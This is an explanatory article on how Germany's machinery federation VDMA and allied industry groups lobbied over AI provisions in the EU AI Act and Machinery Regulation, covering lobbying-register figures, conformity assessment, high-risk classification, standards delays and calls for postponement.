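# The VDMA and the EU AI Act: how Germany's machinery makers lobbied on AI in machines

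## The VDMA and the rules for AI in machines

The VDMA, Germany's federation of machinery and equipment manufacturers, was founded by machine builders in 1892 and is based in Frankfurt. Its members' products include machine tools, robots, pumps, tractors and textile machines. Some of these products now contain artificial intelligence that spots faulty parts in camera images, tunes a process or detects a person near a moving arm. Since 2021 the VDMA has lobbied on how European Union law should treat such systems. The two most important laws are the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and the Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which covers machine safety and replaces the older Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027. The VDMA's main complaint has been "double regulation", industry's term for having to meet overlapping requirements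 for one product under two laws. In July 2026 an amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules. Earlier arguments were about the rules as the EU first enacted them.

### Members, money and allies

Most VDMA members are small or mid-sized. The *VDMA* profile on the website of the OPC Foundation, which maintains a data-exchange standard for industrial equipment, gives a figure of over 3,600 "mainly small and medium size member companies". Size matters in this dispute because much of the cost of documentation and outside testing is fixed, so it weighs more on a small firm. But the VDMA also has large members, and past presidents have come from groups such as Trumpf and Voith. In an April 2026 press release, the VDMA said the sector employs around 3 million people in the EU, more than 1.2 million of them in Germany, and estimated its EU turnover at €900 billion.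 By its count, about 80 percent of the machinery sold in the EU is made there.

The German parliament, the Bundestag, keeps a public register in which lobbyists declare their spending, staff and aims. The VDMA's entry of August 2026 (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) gives figures for 2025, and an earlier version (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2025) gives those for 2024.

| | Entry of December 2025 (finances and staff for 2024) | Entry of August 2026 (finances and staff for 2025) |
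|---|---|---|
| Spending on lobbying | €4.69–4.70 million | €4.24–4.25 million |
| Lobbying staff, full-time equivalents | 16.08 | 15.35 |
| People named as lobbyists | 117 | 116 |
| Members at the end of the year | 3,600 | 3,659 |
| Regulatory projects declared | 105 | 125 |

Spending fell by about a tenth between the two years, while the number of declared projects rose. The 2025 sum equals roughly 5 percent of the €81.28–81.29 million the VDMA collected in membership fees. The lobbying staff is a small part of the federation's workforce, which the VDMA's *Shaping tomorrow's mechanical and plant engineering together* puts at more than 500 worldwide.

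None of these figures covers AI alone. The VDMA's declared projects range from immigration law to hydrogen, and its policy programme for 2026, *Wachstumsimpulse schaffen, Reformen umsetzen!*, devotes two of its roughly thirty pages to digital policy. Besides taking a position on the AI Act, the VDMA supported the European Commission's withdrawal of a proposed directive on liability for AI.

According to the Bundestag entry, five of the VDMA's 116 named lobbyists previously worked for members or parliamentary groups of the Bundestag. The entry also lists public money for the VDMA's own AI work, including €340,001–350,000 in 2025 from the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy for RoX, a project to build a shared data and services system for AI-based robotics.

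The Brussels figures are older. *Hydrogen lobby (and other sectors) as part of the top-100 EU lobby groups*, a spreadsheet of data held by the monitoring website LobbyFacts on 8 September 2023, puts the VDMA's EU lobbying at €3.5 million a year and 20.25 full-time equivalents. Four of its people then held European Parliament passes, and it had had 44 recorded meetings with the Commission. LobbyFacts ranked it 30th among EU lobby groups. These numbers deserve some caution because organisations declare their own budgets, as the campaign group LobbyControl points out in *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), which describes the EU register as "riddled with inaccurate data". The German and EU totals should not be added together, since they cover different years and may count some of the same people twice.

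The VDMA's formal ties to three other associations differ in kind:

- **BDI**, the Federation of German Industries, is the umbrella body for German industry. The VDMA is a member, and both register entries list it.
- **Orgalim** is the Brussels federation of Europe's technology industries. The VDMA helped to found its predecessor in 1954. Neither German register entry includes it among the VDMA's memberships, but Orgalim (2025) lists the VDMA as one of three German national members.
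- **ZVEI** is the German association of the electrical and digital industry. It is a fellow member of Orgalim, and neither the VDMA nor ZVEI belongs to the other. The two work together case by case: the VDMA website carries, for example, a joint call with ZVEI and the digital association Bitkom for a moratorium.

It is not clear why the VDMA's entry in the German lobbying register leaves out Orgalim. The register covers lobbying of the Bundestag and the federal government, but that does not seem to explain the omission, since the August 2026 entry includes WindEurope, which is also in Brussels. Orgalim's membership list may be out of date, as it still shows the VDMA president who left office in 2024, but it is better evidence of membership than an omission from the VDMA's entry. Orgalim also has corporate members, including Siemens, Microsoft and Amazon, so its positions are not simply those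 of machine builders.

### How a machine gets its CE mark

Most machines go on sale in the EU without approval from a public authority. The maker declares that the machine complies with EU law and puts the CE mark on the housing to show this.

The law itself contains only essential requirements, which are goals rather than designs. Under the Machinery Regulation, for instance, moving parts must not injure people and a fault in the control system must not create a hazard. The maker assesses the machine's risks and decides how to meet each goal that applies.

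In practice most makers rely on harmonised standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. Their technical committees, which include engineers from industry, draft it, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A machine that follows the standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Makers may ignore the standard, but then they have to show by other means that their machine meets those requirements, which is harder for a firm without a large legal or testing department. In a position paper on the Commission's requests for standards, the VDMA has complained that harmonised standards often take too long to develop and that the process lacks transparency.

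The maker must then show that the product meets the requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. For most machines the maker does this alone, through its own design and production checks. For some, the law requires a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state; the TÜV companies are the best-known German examples. Depending on the procedure, the maker pays the notified body to test a sample of the design, audit the maker's whole quality system or examine a single machine.

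Whichever route applies, the maker compiles technical documentation, signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the mark. National market surveillance authorities can inspect the product later and order it off the market.

### When AI in a product was high-risk

The AI Act borrows this scheme. Its heaviest duties fall on high-risk AI systems, the most heavily regulated class of permitted uses. Some systems enter that class because of what people use them for, such as screening job applicants. AI in machines mostly entered through Article 6(1), which, as first enacted, had two conditions. Both had to hold:

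1. The AI system is a safety component of a product under one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product.
2. That product must undergo third-party conformity assessment under the same law before it goes on sale or into use.

An important term is "safety component", which the AI Act originally defined more broadly than the Machinery Regulation does. The AI Act's original definition covered any component that either fulfils a safety function or would endanger the health and safety of persons or property if it failed or malfunctioned. Under the Machinery Regulation, the component must have a safety purpose, its failure must endanger people, and it must be sold separately from the machine. A part could therefore be a safety component under the AI Act but not under machinery law.

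Annex I has two parts, and the difference between them later became the centre of the VDMA's campaign. Section A originally contained twelve laws, including those on machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment and medical devices. The AI Act's high-risk rules applied directly to AI in these products. Section B contained eight laws, including those on cars, aircraft, trains, ships' equipment and agricultural vehicles. The high-risk rules did not apply directly to AI in these products, but the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under the product laws. Tractors, which some VDMA members build, were in Section B from the start.

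The maker of a high-risk system under Section A took on these duties:

- **Article 9, risk management.** Identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, test the result, and keep doing so over the system's life.
- **Article 10, data.** Use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Check them for bias.
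- **Article 11, technical documentation.** Describe the system in enough detail, before it goes on sale, for an outside assessor to judge it.
- **Article 12, records.** Build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- **Article 13, information for users.** Supply instructions that state how accurate the system is and where it performs badly.
- **Article 14, human oversight.** Design the system so that a person can understand its output well enough to override or stop it.
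- **Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** Reach an appropriate level of each and keep it, including against tampering with the training data.
- **Article 17, quality management.** Run a documented system covering all of this, in proportion to the size of the company.

Some of these duties resemble what machine builders already do, since machinery law also requires a risk assessment, technical documentation and instructions. This overlap is the factual basis for the complaint about double regulation. Other duties, especially those on training data, had no close counterpart in traditional machine safety.

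The original Act contained provisions to limit duplication. Article 8(2) let makers fold the AI tests and paperwork into the documentation they already kept under product law, and Article 43(3) put the AI requirements into the existing product assessment, so that a machine would not go through two procedures. Makers could therefore use one file and one assessor for both laws, but they still faced two sets of requirements, with separate definitions and, in time, separate standards. Article 6(1) and its duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. Breaching those duties could lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

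### Which machines needed a notified body

Because Article 6(1) applied only where a third party had to assess the product, the Machinery Regulation in effect decided which AI in machines was high-risk. Its Annex I, a different list from the AI Act's annex of the same name, sorts machines into groups. The VDMA had lobbied over its contents while the law was in draft. As enacted, Part A has six categories for which a notified body is compulsory:

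1. removable mechanical transmission devices, such as the shaft that carries power from a tractor to an implement, including their guards;
2. guards for those devices;
3. lifts for servicing vehicles;
4. portable cartridge-operated fixing machines, such as nail guns with an explosive charge, and other impact machinery of that kind;
5. safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions;
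6. machinery with embedded systems of that kind, where the systems have not come onto the market separately, and only in respect of those systems.

Part B has nineteen more categories, including certain circular saws, chainsaws, metal presses and devices that detect the presence of people. For these, the maker may do the assessment alone if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise it needs a notified body. Machines in neither part, including ordinary industrial robots, need only the maker's own assessment.

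Unlike the rest of Part A, the two AI categories single out a technique. A conventional light curtain and a learning camera may do the same job on the same machine, but only the camera can fall into Part A. The categories also linked the two laws, because machine learning in a safety function triggered compulsory assessment under the Machinery Regulation, and that assessment satisfied one of the AI Act's two conditions for high risk.

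### A robot arm and a bearing

For example, an unfenced robot arm might sort parts on an open factory floor. A camera monitors the surrounding area, a machine-learning model recognises people in the image, and the arm stops when someone comes too close. The model continues to adapt to its surroundings after installation. The camera system performs a safety function, so it is a safety component of a machine, and machinery was in Section A. If a specialist firm sells the camera system separately, the system falls under category 5 of Part A. If the robot maker develops it and builds it in, category 6 applies, and the notified body examines the camera system but not the rest of the robot. In both cases, the system meets both conditions of Article 6(1) and is high-risk. The AI Act's duties fall on the specialist firm if it sells the system separately, and on the robot maker if it builds the system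 in under its own name.

Now suppose the same robot has vibration sensors on its joints, and software uses their readings to predict when a bearing will wear out, so that the maintenance crew can order a replacement. If the prediction is wrong, the arm stops unexpectedly and production halts for an afternoon. The software has no safety function and its failure endangers nobody, so it is neither a safety component nor high-risk, however sophisticated the model is.

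Neither result is entirely certain. The result for the camera is in doubt because the Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Many industrial models learn only before delivery and then stay fixed, and on the wording alone it is arguable whether they count. A fixed camera model that fell outside Part A would still fall under Part B as a device for detecting people. Its maker could then avoid the notified body by following harmonised standards, but Article 43(3) of the AI Act allowed this only if the maker had also followed harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, for the AI requirements.

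The AI Act's reference to property makes the bearing software hard to classify. A bearing that seizes without warning can wreck an expensive machine, and on a broad reading, software that fails to predict this endangers property. This makes no difference for the sorting robot, because bearing software does not bring a machine into Part A and no third party has to assess the robot. It could matter for a lift used to service vehicles, because a notified body has to assess the whole lift in any case. Whether the lift's wear-prediction software was high-risk would therefore have depended entirely on how broadly one read "safety component".

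## The two draft laws, 2021–2023

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed both the AI Act and a regulation to replace the Machinery Directive of 2006. A Commission report had concluded in February 2020 that EU product safety law, including the directive, had gaps on AI, connected devices and robotics. The Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) for the machinery proposal said that the two laws needed matching safety requirements, definitions and assessment procedures, so that businesses would face no duplication or unnecessary burden. The Commission had therefore accepted this standard before the VDMA began its campaign, and the VDMA would judge the result by it. The German labour ministry also hoped for alignment: *Revision der EU-Maschinenrichtlinie* (Moritz, 2021) described the joint publication as a chance to fit the two laws together and improve safety.

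### What the drafts required

The directive listed 23 kinds of dangerous machines and safety devices, including circular saws and presses. Makers could assess these products themselves if they followed harmonised standards that covered all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they needed a notified body. Under the draft regulation, every product on the list would have needed a notified body, even if its maker followed the standards.

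The European Commission (2021) titled the new list "High-risk machinery products". KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standard-setting, found in its *Briefing zum Kommissionsvorschlag für eine Verordnung (EU) über Maschinenprodukte* (2021) that the Commission had copied the directive's list and added two entries on AI, numbers 24 and 25. Entry 24, as Bitkom (2021) quoted it, was "Software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems". Entry 25 covered machines with built-in AI systems that ensure safety functions.

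Because of the word "including", entry 24 also covered conventional safety software without AI. Neither entry was limited to systems that keep learning after delivery. A safety camera whose model stays fixed after delivery would clearly have needed a notified body under this draft, although its status under the final law is open to argument.

The draft AI Act classed AI in a product as high-risk if it had a safety role and product law required outside assessment. These two conditions later became Article 6(1). Since the machinery draft required outside assessment for all AI with a safety function, such AI would have met both conditions automatically. Most AI that sorts parts or plans maintenance would not have been high-risk. Critics sometimes missed this limit. Robotics 24/7's *Robotics Leaders Ask Policymakers to Reconsider EU AI Act*, for example, reported that the proposals would require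 certification of "any machinery using AI".

The definition of AI was also broad. The draft AI Act defined an AI system by the techniques used to build it, which it listed in an annex: (a) machine learning, (b) logic- and knowledge-based methods such as expert systems, and (c) statistical, search and optimisation methods. Engineers had used some of the techniques in (b) and (c) in industrial control for decades, so the definition, read literally, covered a good deal of ordinary machine software.

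### The VDMA's factsheet and the robotics warning

The VDMA gave its view of the AI Act in a one-page factsheet of 1 September 2021, *Vorschlag für ein EU-KI-Gesetz*, subtitled "Less would be more". The federation supported an EU legal framework for AI. It called uniform rules important for fundamental rights and for Europe as a place to develop AI, and it endorsed the draft's principles of good data management and appropriate transparency.

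The VDMA's main objection was that lawmakers would fix the risk classes, leaving manufacturers no room to analyse the risk of a particular application and choose suitable measures. It considered the "high-risk" rating of AI in machines excessive, for example, and expected the heaviest unnecessary burden to fall on products that other laws already covered. It also thought the draft had too many detailed requirements for a law meant to apply to every sector. The factsheet cites a VDMA survey in which 42 percent of machine builders wanted to recruit staff for AI.

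The factsheet contains no proposal to narrow the definition of AI or to move machinery to a different part of the AI Act, and it does not mention notified bodies. Demands on the definition and on notified bodies came from the VDMA's robotics association and from allied federations.

The robotics association went further on 8 December 2021. The VDMA Robotics + Automation Association, EUnited Robotics (a European association of robot suppliers), the International Federation of Robotics and the investor REInvest Robotics jointly warned that the two proposals would cause "severe damage" to small businesses, robotics companies and innovation. REInvest issued the press release, which ANSA (2021), the Italian news agency, carried in full. The four organisations had four demands:

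- limit the AI Act to "essential human rights risks";
- let makers declare conformity themselves under both laws;
- enforce the existing machinery rules better;
- work towards a global framework.

The first of these would have left the physical safety of machines to machinery law alone. That was a much larger change than the VDMA had requested in September, when it objected to the rating of machine AI but accepted the framework.

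The release called the four "the most influential voices in robotics and automation", but they were not fully independent of one another. Patrick Schwarzkopf was managing director of the VDMA's robotics association and a director of EUnited Robotics. REInvest's chief executive, Esben Østergaard, had founded the robot maker Universal Robots and now invested in robotics start-ups. The International Federation of Robotics had been preparing a common position since September, when its president, Milton Guerry, complained that lawmakers overestimated the role of "unpredictable AI" in industry (*President's Report by Milton Guerry*, 2021).

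### Allied papers

Other federations published their own papers, which were not VDMA statements. In February 2022, Orgalim proposed amendments removing groups (b) and (c) from the list of AI techniques, which would have left only machine learning. It also argued that the Commission could not sensibly add "similar" techniques later unless the law first defined AI (Orgalim, 2022).

CECIMO, the European association of machine tool makers, objected to the label "high-risk". In its paper *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, it pointed out that since 1993 EU law had allowed only machines whose risks the maker had eliminated or reduced as far as possible. It argued that a machine on sale therefore could not be "high-risk", and that customers might think worse of a press labelled that way. The disagreement was partly about what the term meant, since the Commission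 was referring to the danger a machine poses if its protection fails, and CECIMO to the danger that remains when the protection works. CECIMO's more practical concern was that the Commission would be able to amend the list as technology progressed, so it wanted clear criteria for adding machines.

The broadest attack on outside certification was DigitalEurope's *Joint Industry Statement on Priorities for the Machinery Products Regulation* (2021), dated 4 October. Its signatories called compulsory certification "unjustified", "disproportionate" and "uncompetitive". They welcomed other parts of the proposal, including digital manuals and the change from a directive to a regulation, which applies in the same form in every member state. Agence Europe's *‘machinery’ directive, industry publishes priorities for future regulation* (2021) lists seventeen signatories, including Orgalim, CECIMO and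 EUnited but not the VDMA.

### Did machinery law already cover AI?

These groups' shared argument began with the claim that existing law was enough. Orgalim had made this case in February 2019, before there was a draft. It argued that the directive set safety goals without prescribing technology, that more than 800 harmonised standards supported it, and that manufacturers had used AI safely for decades, and it recommended leaving the directive unchanged. ZVEI (2021) added that a product with built-in AI can act only within its intended purpose, which limits what can go wrong.

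The Commission's own evaluation of the directive gives this some support, since most stakeholders thought the law took new technology into account to a moderate or large extent. A rule that moving parts must not injure anyone applies to a robot whatever software controls it.

But the European Commission also found gaps in the directive. Software with a safety function did not count as a safety component if a firm sold it separately, which most of the stakeholders consulted saw as a defect. The directive assumed that a mobile machine has a driver or operator. It did not require control systems to prevent unsafe or unpredictable results while a machine learns. Most stakeholders also thought it dealt inadequately with people and robots working side by side. On this point, industry associations and manufacturers themselves mentioned cybersecurity and the lack of physical separation.

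ZVEI's point about intended purpose is weakest for machines that learn in use. The Commission warned that such a machine could begin to operate in ways its designer had not considered in the original risk assessment. ZVEI's argument seems much stronger for a model that stays fixed after delivery.

Even so, the EU could have closed the gap by adding safety requirements for learning systems and still let makers check their own compliance. Justifying compulsory certification by notified bodies required separate evidence that self-assessment was failing.

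### The evidence on accidents and faulty products

That evidence was thin. According to the impact assessment, nobody tracked industrial robot accidents at EU level. The Commission cited a French study of accidents in industrial automation, in which malfunctions accounted for more than half of the accidents involving sensors. Two-thirds of those malfunctions had causes such as human error, poor maintenance or insufficient connectivity. These findings cover sensors in general and do not separate out AI.

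The main figures on listed machines came from Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products. Of 138 machinery products reported since 2017, 60 (43 percent) were on the directive's high-risk list: 37 brush cutters, 11 circular saws, 8 vehicle lifts and 4 log splitters. The Commission could not establish what share of all such products broke the rules or how many accidents they caused. The proposal also needed a comparison of self-assessed and certified machines, which these figures do not provide. Some of the products came from outside the EU, and none of the four types depends on AI.

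The seventeen associations were therefore right that the Commission had not shown certified machines to be safer. KAN also found the impact assessment's justification insufficient. Its criticism carries more weight than the same complaint from a manufacturers' federation because its members include trade unions and public authorities as well as employers.

The accident record could not show whether AI in machines was safe, because there was no EU-wide data on robot accidents. The Commission also found that manufacturers were still using AI in only a few ways. Lawmakers had to decide how much caution to apply to a technology with little history.

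Some market surveillance authorities and notified bodies told the Commission that outside certification produces safer machines and reduces the need for authorities to step in later. Notified bodies, unlike the authorities, earn fees from this work. Several authorities wanted machines with AI safety functions on the list. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) later defended the requirement for AI when industry groups sought to postpone it.

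Østergaard preferred stricter enforcement, and told Robotics 24/7 that many devices on sale in Europe broke the existing rules. The Safety Gate reports are consistent with this. But he also said that safety-rated systems need predictability and that "you can't do that with deep learning or neural networks." If he was right, few machine builders would have used these techniques for safety in the near term, and the requirement would have cost them less than the warning suggested. The lack of predictability is also a reason to require an independent check on any who did.

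### What certification would cost small firms

The industry had a stronger argument on cost. The Commission acknowledged that outside assessment is costly, and it counted about 98 percent of the EU's machinery companies as small or medium-sized. In an article for the think tank CEPA, Østergaard argued that large businesses have the time and money for repeated visits by a certification team, but start-ups do not. The joint statement of October 2021 added that makers of machines built in small series must spread the same assessment cost over fewer sales. It also said that the Commission's cost estimate was much too low because it left out staff, logistics, planning and lost time.

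The competence of notified bodies was another worry. Citing manufacturers' experience, an unsigned industry article, *The mandatory third-party certification on so-called "high-risk" machines* (2021), reported that these bodies vary widely in knowledge and often struggle to assess new technology such as AI. This is plausible for a new field, though the problem would probably ease as the bodies gained practice.

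The effect would have depended on the product. The maker of a circular saw would have lost a choice it had. The maker of a learning safety system that was not on the old list would have gone from no compulsory outside assessment to assessment in every case. This second group would have faced a new cost, though much of the risk that the Commission had described was also new.

### From the drafts to the adopted laws

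Governments and members of the European Parliament soon began to cut back the machinery proposal. By December 2021 a draft report for the Parliament's internal market committee had proposed keeping self-declaration, and the robotics groups praised it. In comments that the Council of the EU collected in March 2022, the Czech Republic agreed to split the list in two, with certification compulsory only for the first part. Denmark accepted the shorter compulsory list as a compromise and was willing to shorten it further. Portugal suggested a heading without the words "high-risk".

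The committee nevertheless remained strict on AI, voting on 3 May 2022 for tougher outside assessment of products that endanger people, including machines with AI, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs tighten control conditions on AI-driven machines*. Its lead negotiator, the Slovak member Ivan Štefanec, spoke of AI systems with "self-determining and evolving behaviour", a phrase close to the wording of the final law. Parliament and Council reached agreement on 15 December 2022 (European Commission, *Commission welcomes political agreement on new rules*, 2022), and Parliament approved the text on 18 April 2023.

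The AI Act took longer. *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), a position paper from German industry, dates the Council's position to the end of 2022 and the Parliament's to June 2023. In early 2023 twelve European associations, including Orgalim, CECIMO and EUnited but again not the VDMA, jointly asked lawmakers to treat AI in products as high-risk only where product law itself required outside assessment. The draft already contained that condition, so they were largely defending the existing text. They also wanted to limit the rules to products with evolving behaviour, to fit AI quality management into the systems makers already ran, and to let firms divide responsibilities by contract.

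The table compares the main demands with the two laws as adopted.

| Demand | Who made it | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Let makers assess listed machines themselves | VDMA's robotics association and its partners; the seventeen associations | Largely met. Of 25 categories, 19 allow it if the maker follows harmonised standards; six require a notified body. |
| Drop the label "high-risk" for machines | CECIMO | Met in the Machinery Regulation. The AI Act kept the term for AI systems. |
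| Limit the AI entries to evolving behaviour | The twelve associations | Met through the Machinery Regulation's list. |
| Narrow the definition of AI | Orgalim | Partly met. The list of techniques went, and recital 12 excludes software that only executes rules written by people. Logic- and knowledge-based methods can still count. |
| Replace fixed risk classes with case-by-case analysis | VDMA | Not met for AI in products. |
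| Limit the AI Act to human rights risks | VDMA's robotics association and its partners | Not met. |
| Fit AI quality management into existing systems | The twelve associations | Met in Article 17(3) of the AI Act. |
| Prefer harmonised standards to Commission specifications | The seventeen and the twelve associations | Largely met. Specifications remain as a fallback. |

The final Machinery Regulation also addressed, weakly, some of the concerns about small firms. In the recitals of the European Parliament's *Machinery* (2023), lawmakers asked notified bodies to "consider" lower fees for small and medium-sized companies but did not require them to charge less. The same text closed gaps that the Commission had found. Safety software sold separately now counts as a safety component, and a maker's risk assessment must cover how a machine's behaviour is meant to evolve.

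Machine builders gained most under the AI Act through the Machinery Regulation, because each product that could avoid a notified body could also avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties. Conventional safety software came off the list of products that had to go through a notified body, and the new wording on AI focused on systems that evolve.

The overlap remained for the systems still on the list. The Commission had put machinery law among the product laws to which the AI Act's high-risk rules applied directly, and Parliament and the Council kept it there, in Section A of Annex I, when they adopted the Act in 2024.

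## Standards, guidance and the calls for delay from 2024

When the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, makers of safety systems that learn had two dates to prepare for. From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation would require a notified body to examine such systems. From 2 August 2027, the systems would also have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements. According to the VDMA's *Machinery Directive* web page, makers must apply the old directive until 19 January 2027 and the regulation from the next day, so they have one day to switch their declarations of conformity.

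Both laws leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which were late. Without them, makers would have had to decide for themselves how much training data a person-detecting camera needs, for example, and then convince a notified body that they were right.

### The state of the standards

The Commission's request for AI Act standards covers ten subjects that largely follow the Act's list of duties, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is drafting the standards. Gorenflos López (2025), the VDMA's policy officer for technical regulation, described progress up to September 2025 in *Regulierte Intelligenz*, a talk at an event of the German accident insurer for wood and metal firms. Gorenflos López expected most of the standards to be at least 12 months later than currently planned. On that estimate they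 would appear between July and December 2027, some a few weeks before the August deadline and others after it.

JTC 21 had already taken shortcuts. Its schedule allowed 52 weeks from the first working draft to publication, with translation left until afterwards and no assessment by the outside consultants who usually check for the Commission whether a standard fits the law.

Machinery has its own standardisation request, M/605, which the Commission adopted on 20 January 2025. Its standards for AI safety features are to build on the AI Act standards, so a delay to the AI Act standards also delays the machinery standards. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), held in April, the representative of CEN and CENELEC knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and thought this might be because few machines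 seemed to use AI for safety.

An EU Court of Justice ruling on access to standards in March 2024 made matters worse. The copyright problems that followed led CEN and CENELEC to stop offering standards for citation in the Official Journal. They resumed in October 2024 with purely European standards, but the problem remained for most of the general machinery safety standards, which are joint texts with the international body ISO. Until the Commission cites a standard, manufacturers who follow it get no presumption of conformity.

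| Document | Target date | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act standards | End of 2024 for the first standards; 2 February 2026 at the latest | In September 2025, JTC 21 planned to finish most of them between July and December 2026; the VDMA's officer expected at least a year more |
| High-priority machinery standards under M/605 | 20 January 2026 | In April 2025, no machinery committee was known to be working specifically on AI |
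| Commission guidelines on high-risk AI | February 2026 | Draft of 19 May 2026 |
| Official guide to the Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | In April 2025, the Commission was still recruiting drafting groups |

The final guidelines on high-risk AI were due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

### Which AI is high-risk?

Firms also had to find out whether the duties covered their products. The VDMA wrote a non-binding FAQ on the AI Act with the law firm FPS and announced a second edition on its *Artificial Intelligence* page. It also offers members short factsheets and a step-by-step guide for machine builders on when AI in a machine is high-risk.

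In the September 2025 talk, Gorenflos López explained the two conditions of Article 6(1). For the second, third-party assessment, the slides cited the two "self-evolving" categories in Part A of the Machinery Regulation's list. They also quoted a recital that excludes software that can neither learn nor evolve and only carries out certain automated functions. According to the slides, many gradations are possible between such software and a fully self-evolving system. The slides listed official guidance, with a question mark, as something that might settle the matter.

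The meaning of "self-evolving" had already caused an argument in the Commission's expert group that April. CEMA, the European association of agricultural machinery makers, said the term covered only AI that continues to learn after it enters service. The Commission replied that the test was whether the machine's action or reaction was predictable. By that test, a camera model that stays fixed after delivery might well need assessment by a notified body, because its maker cannot foresee how it will classify every image. CEMA had called it nonsense to send even basic, deterministic AI to outside assessors, but agreed that systems making unpredictable decisions belonged on the list.

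The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) then took a wider view of safety components than the VDMA's slides. It uses only the AI Act's own, broader definition to decide what counts as one. Its example for machinery is a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and stops or slows the robot.

Maintenance software is harder to classify. In *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the implementation of the AI Act's rules* (2025), the German Bar Association had asked about software that predicts when an industrial hydraulic press needs maintenance. It wanted to know whether such software would be a safety component because maintenance prevents dangerous failures, or only if it controlled something like the emergency stop. The association represents lawyers rather than manufacturers, so its question is good evidence that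 the law was unclear. Under the draft guidelines, such software has a safety function if its purpose is to detect wear in parts whose failure could harm people or physically damage property. Purely financial loss does not count.

This answer would also cover software meant to stop a bearing from seizing and wrecking the machine. Such software would be high-risk on a lift for servicing vehicles, but still not on the sorting robot. DIHK, the umbrella body of the German chambers of commerce, wanted the high-risk class to focus on genuinely safety-critical, autonomous systems and to exclude uses such as predictive maintenance.

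The draft's interpretation of "third-party conformity assessment" could have affected many more machines. According to the European Commission, an AI safety component is high-risk if it is in a product listed in Part B of the machinery list, such as certain saws and presses, even if the maker follows harmonised standards and does the whole assessment itself. In April 2025 the Commission had named only the AI categories in Part A as high-risk, and had left open what would happen if missing standards forced a maker to use a notified body.

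The Commission argued that the law allows self-assessment for these products only because manufacturers must then follow the standards, which provides comparable scrutiny. It also cited a recital in the new Toy Safety Regulation, which says that a manufacturer's choice of procedure should not affect whether AI in a toy is high-risk. The draft extends this recital to machinery by analogy. But Article 6(1) refers to a product that "is required to undergo" third-party assessment, and a saw whose maker follows the standards is not. The Commission's reading has a reasonable safety rationale but fits the wording poorly.

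It would have reversed part of what machine builders gained in 2023, when lawmakers kept self-assessment for 19 of the 25 categories. They could still have avoided the notified body in some cases, but not the AI Act's duties on data, records and human oversight. The guidelines are not binding, and the AI Omnibus changed the rules for machinery two months later. But the VDMA was right to complain about legal uncertainty, since the Commission's answer in 2025 was narrower than its answer in 2026.

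### The calls for delay

The VDMA sent a six-page paper on the AI Act to members of the Bundestag on 13 March 2025. The VDMA's *AI Act* (2024), the lobbying register entry that lists the paper, summarises its position. As in 2021, the VDMA supported uniform EU rules. It warned that the Act could unsettle smaller companies in particular and hinder the spread of AI in applications with less potential to scale. The summary does not mention a postponement, though the VDMA called for a moratorium together with ZVEI and Bitkom.

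In *Verschlankung des AI Acts* (June 2025), ZVEI proposed exempting Section A products from the AI Act and writing any AI requirements that were still necessary into the product laws. As an alternative, it proposed moving Section A into Section B. It also asked for the Act's deadlines to depend on the standards, with companies given 24 months to adapt after the standards were published. It pointed out that the first standards were originally due by the end of 2024. Under ZVEI's proposal, the duties would have started between July and December 2029 if the VDMA officer's estimate of the delay was right.

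If lawmakers refused to move the deadlines, ZVEI wanted makers to be able to assess their own products until the standards were ready. Otherwise, it argued, the lack of standards would push many makers towards notified bodies at the same time. ZVEI (2025) repeated this warning in October, predicting a considerable bottleneck in approvals.

This argument is strong for Part B products. When EUnited asked the Commission in April 2025 whether makers would be exempt from outside certification if standards were late, the Commission said this was not legally possible. The argument is weaker for the self-evolving safety systems in Part A, which a notified body must assess whether or not a standard exists. The lack of standards makes their assessment harder and less predictable.

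To support its case, ZVEI cited a survey of its members, without giving the number of respondents. Of those that responded, 65 percent did not yet know how they would implement the Act, 85 percent said that in its current form it did not make them more competitive, and only 30 percent agreed that it increased legal certainty. The first result is the most useful for the timetable because it concerns preparation rather than opinion. ZVEI's *Potenzial Industrieller KI entfesseln, Doppelregulierung abbauen* (2025), which followed in July, repeated the demands for an exemption and for 24 months, and presented industrial AI as an area where Germany could still lead.

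Another request concerned the Machinery Regulation itself. In September 2025, a group of industry organisations sent the Commission the *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). It is not clear whether the VDMA was among the co-signatories, so the paper should not be treated as a VDMA position. The group had two demands:

- delay the regulation's new cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, takes full effect;
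- delay the assessment rules for the two AI categories until at least 24 months after the official guide to the regulation has settled what they mean.

The group justified the cybersecurity demand more simply. It argued that manufacturers would otherwise have to adapt to two overlapping sets of requirements within eleven months, and it did not expect the relevant standards until late 2026.

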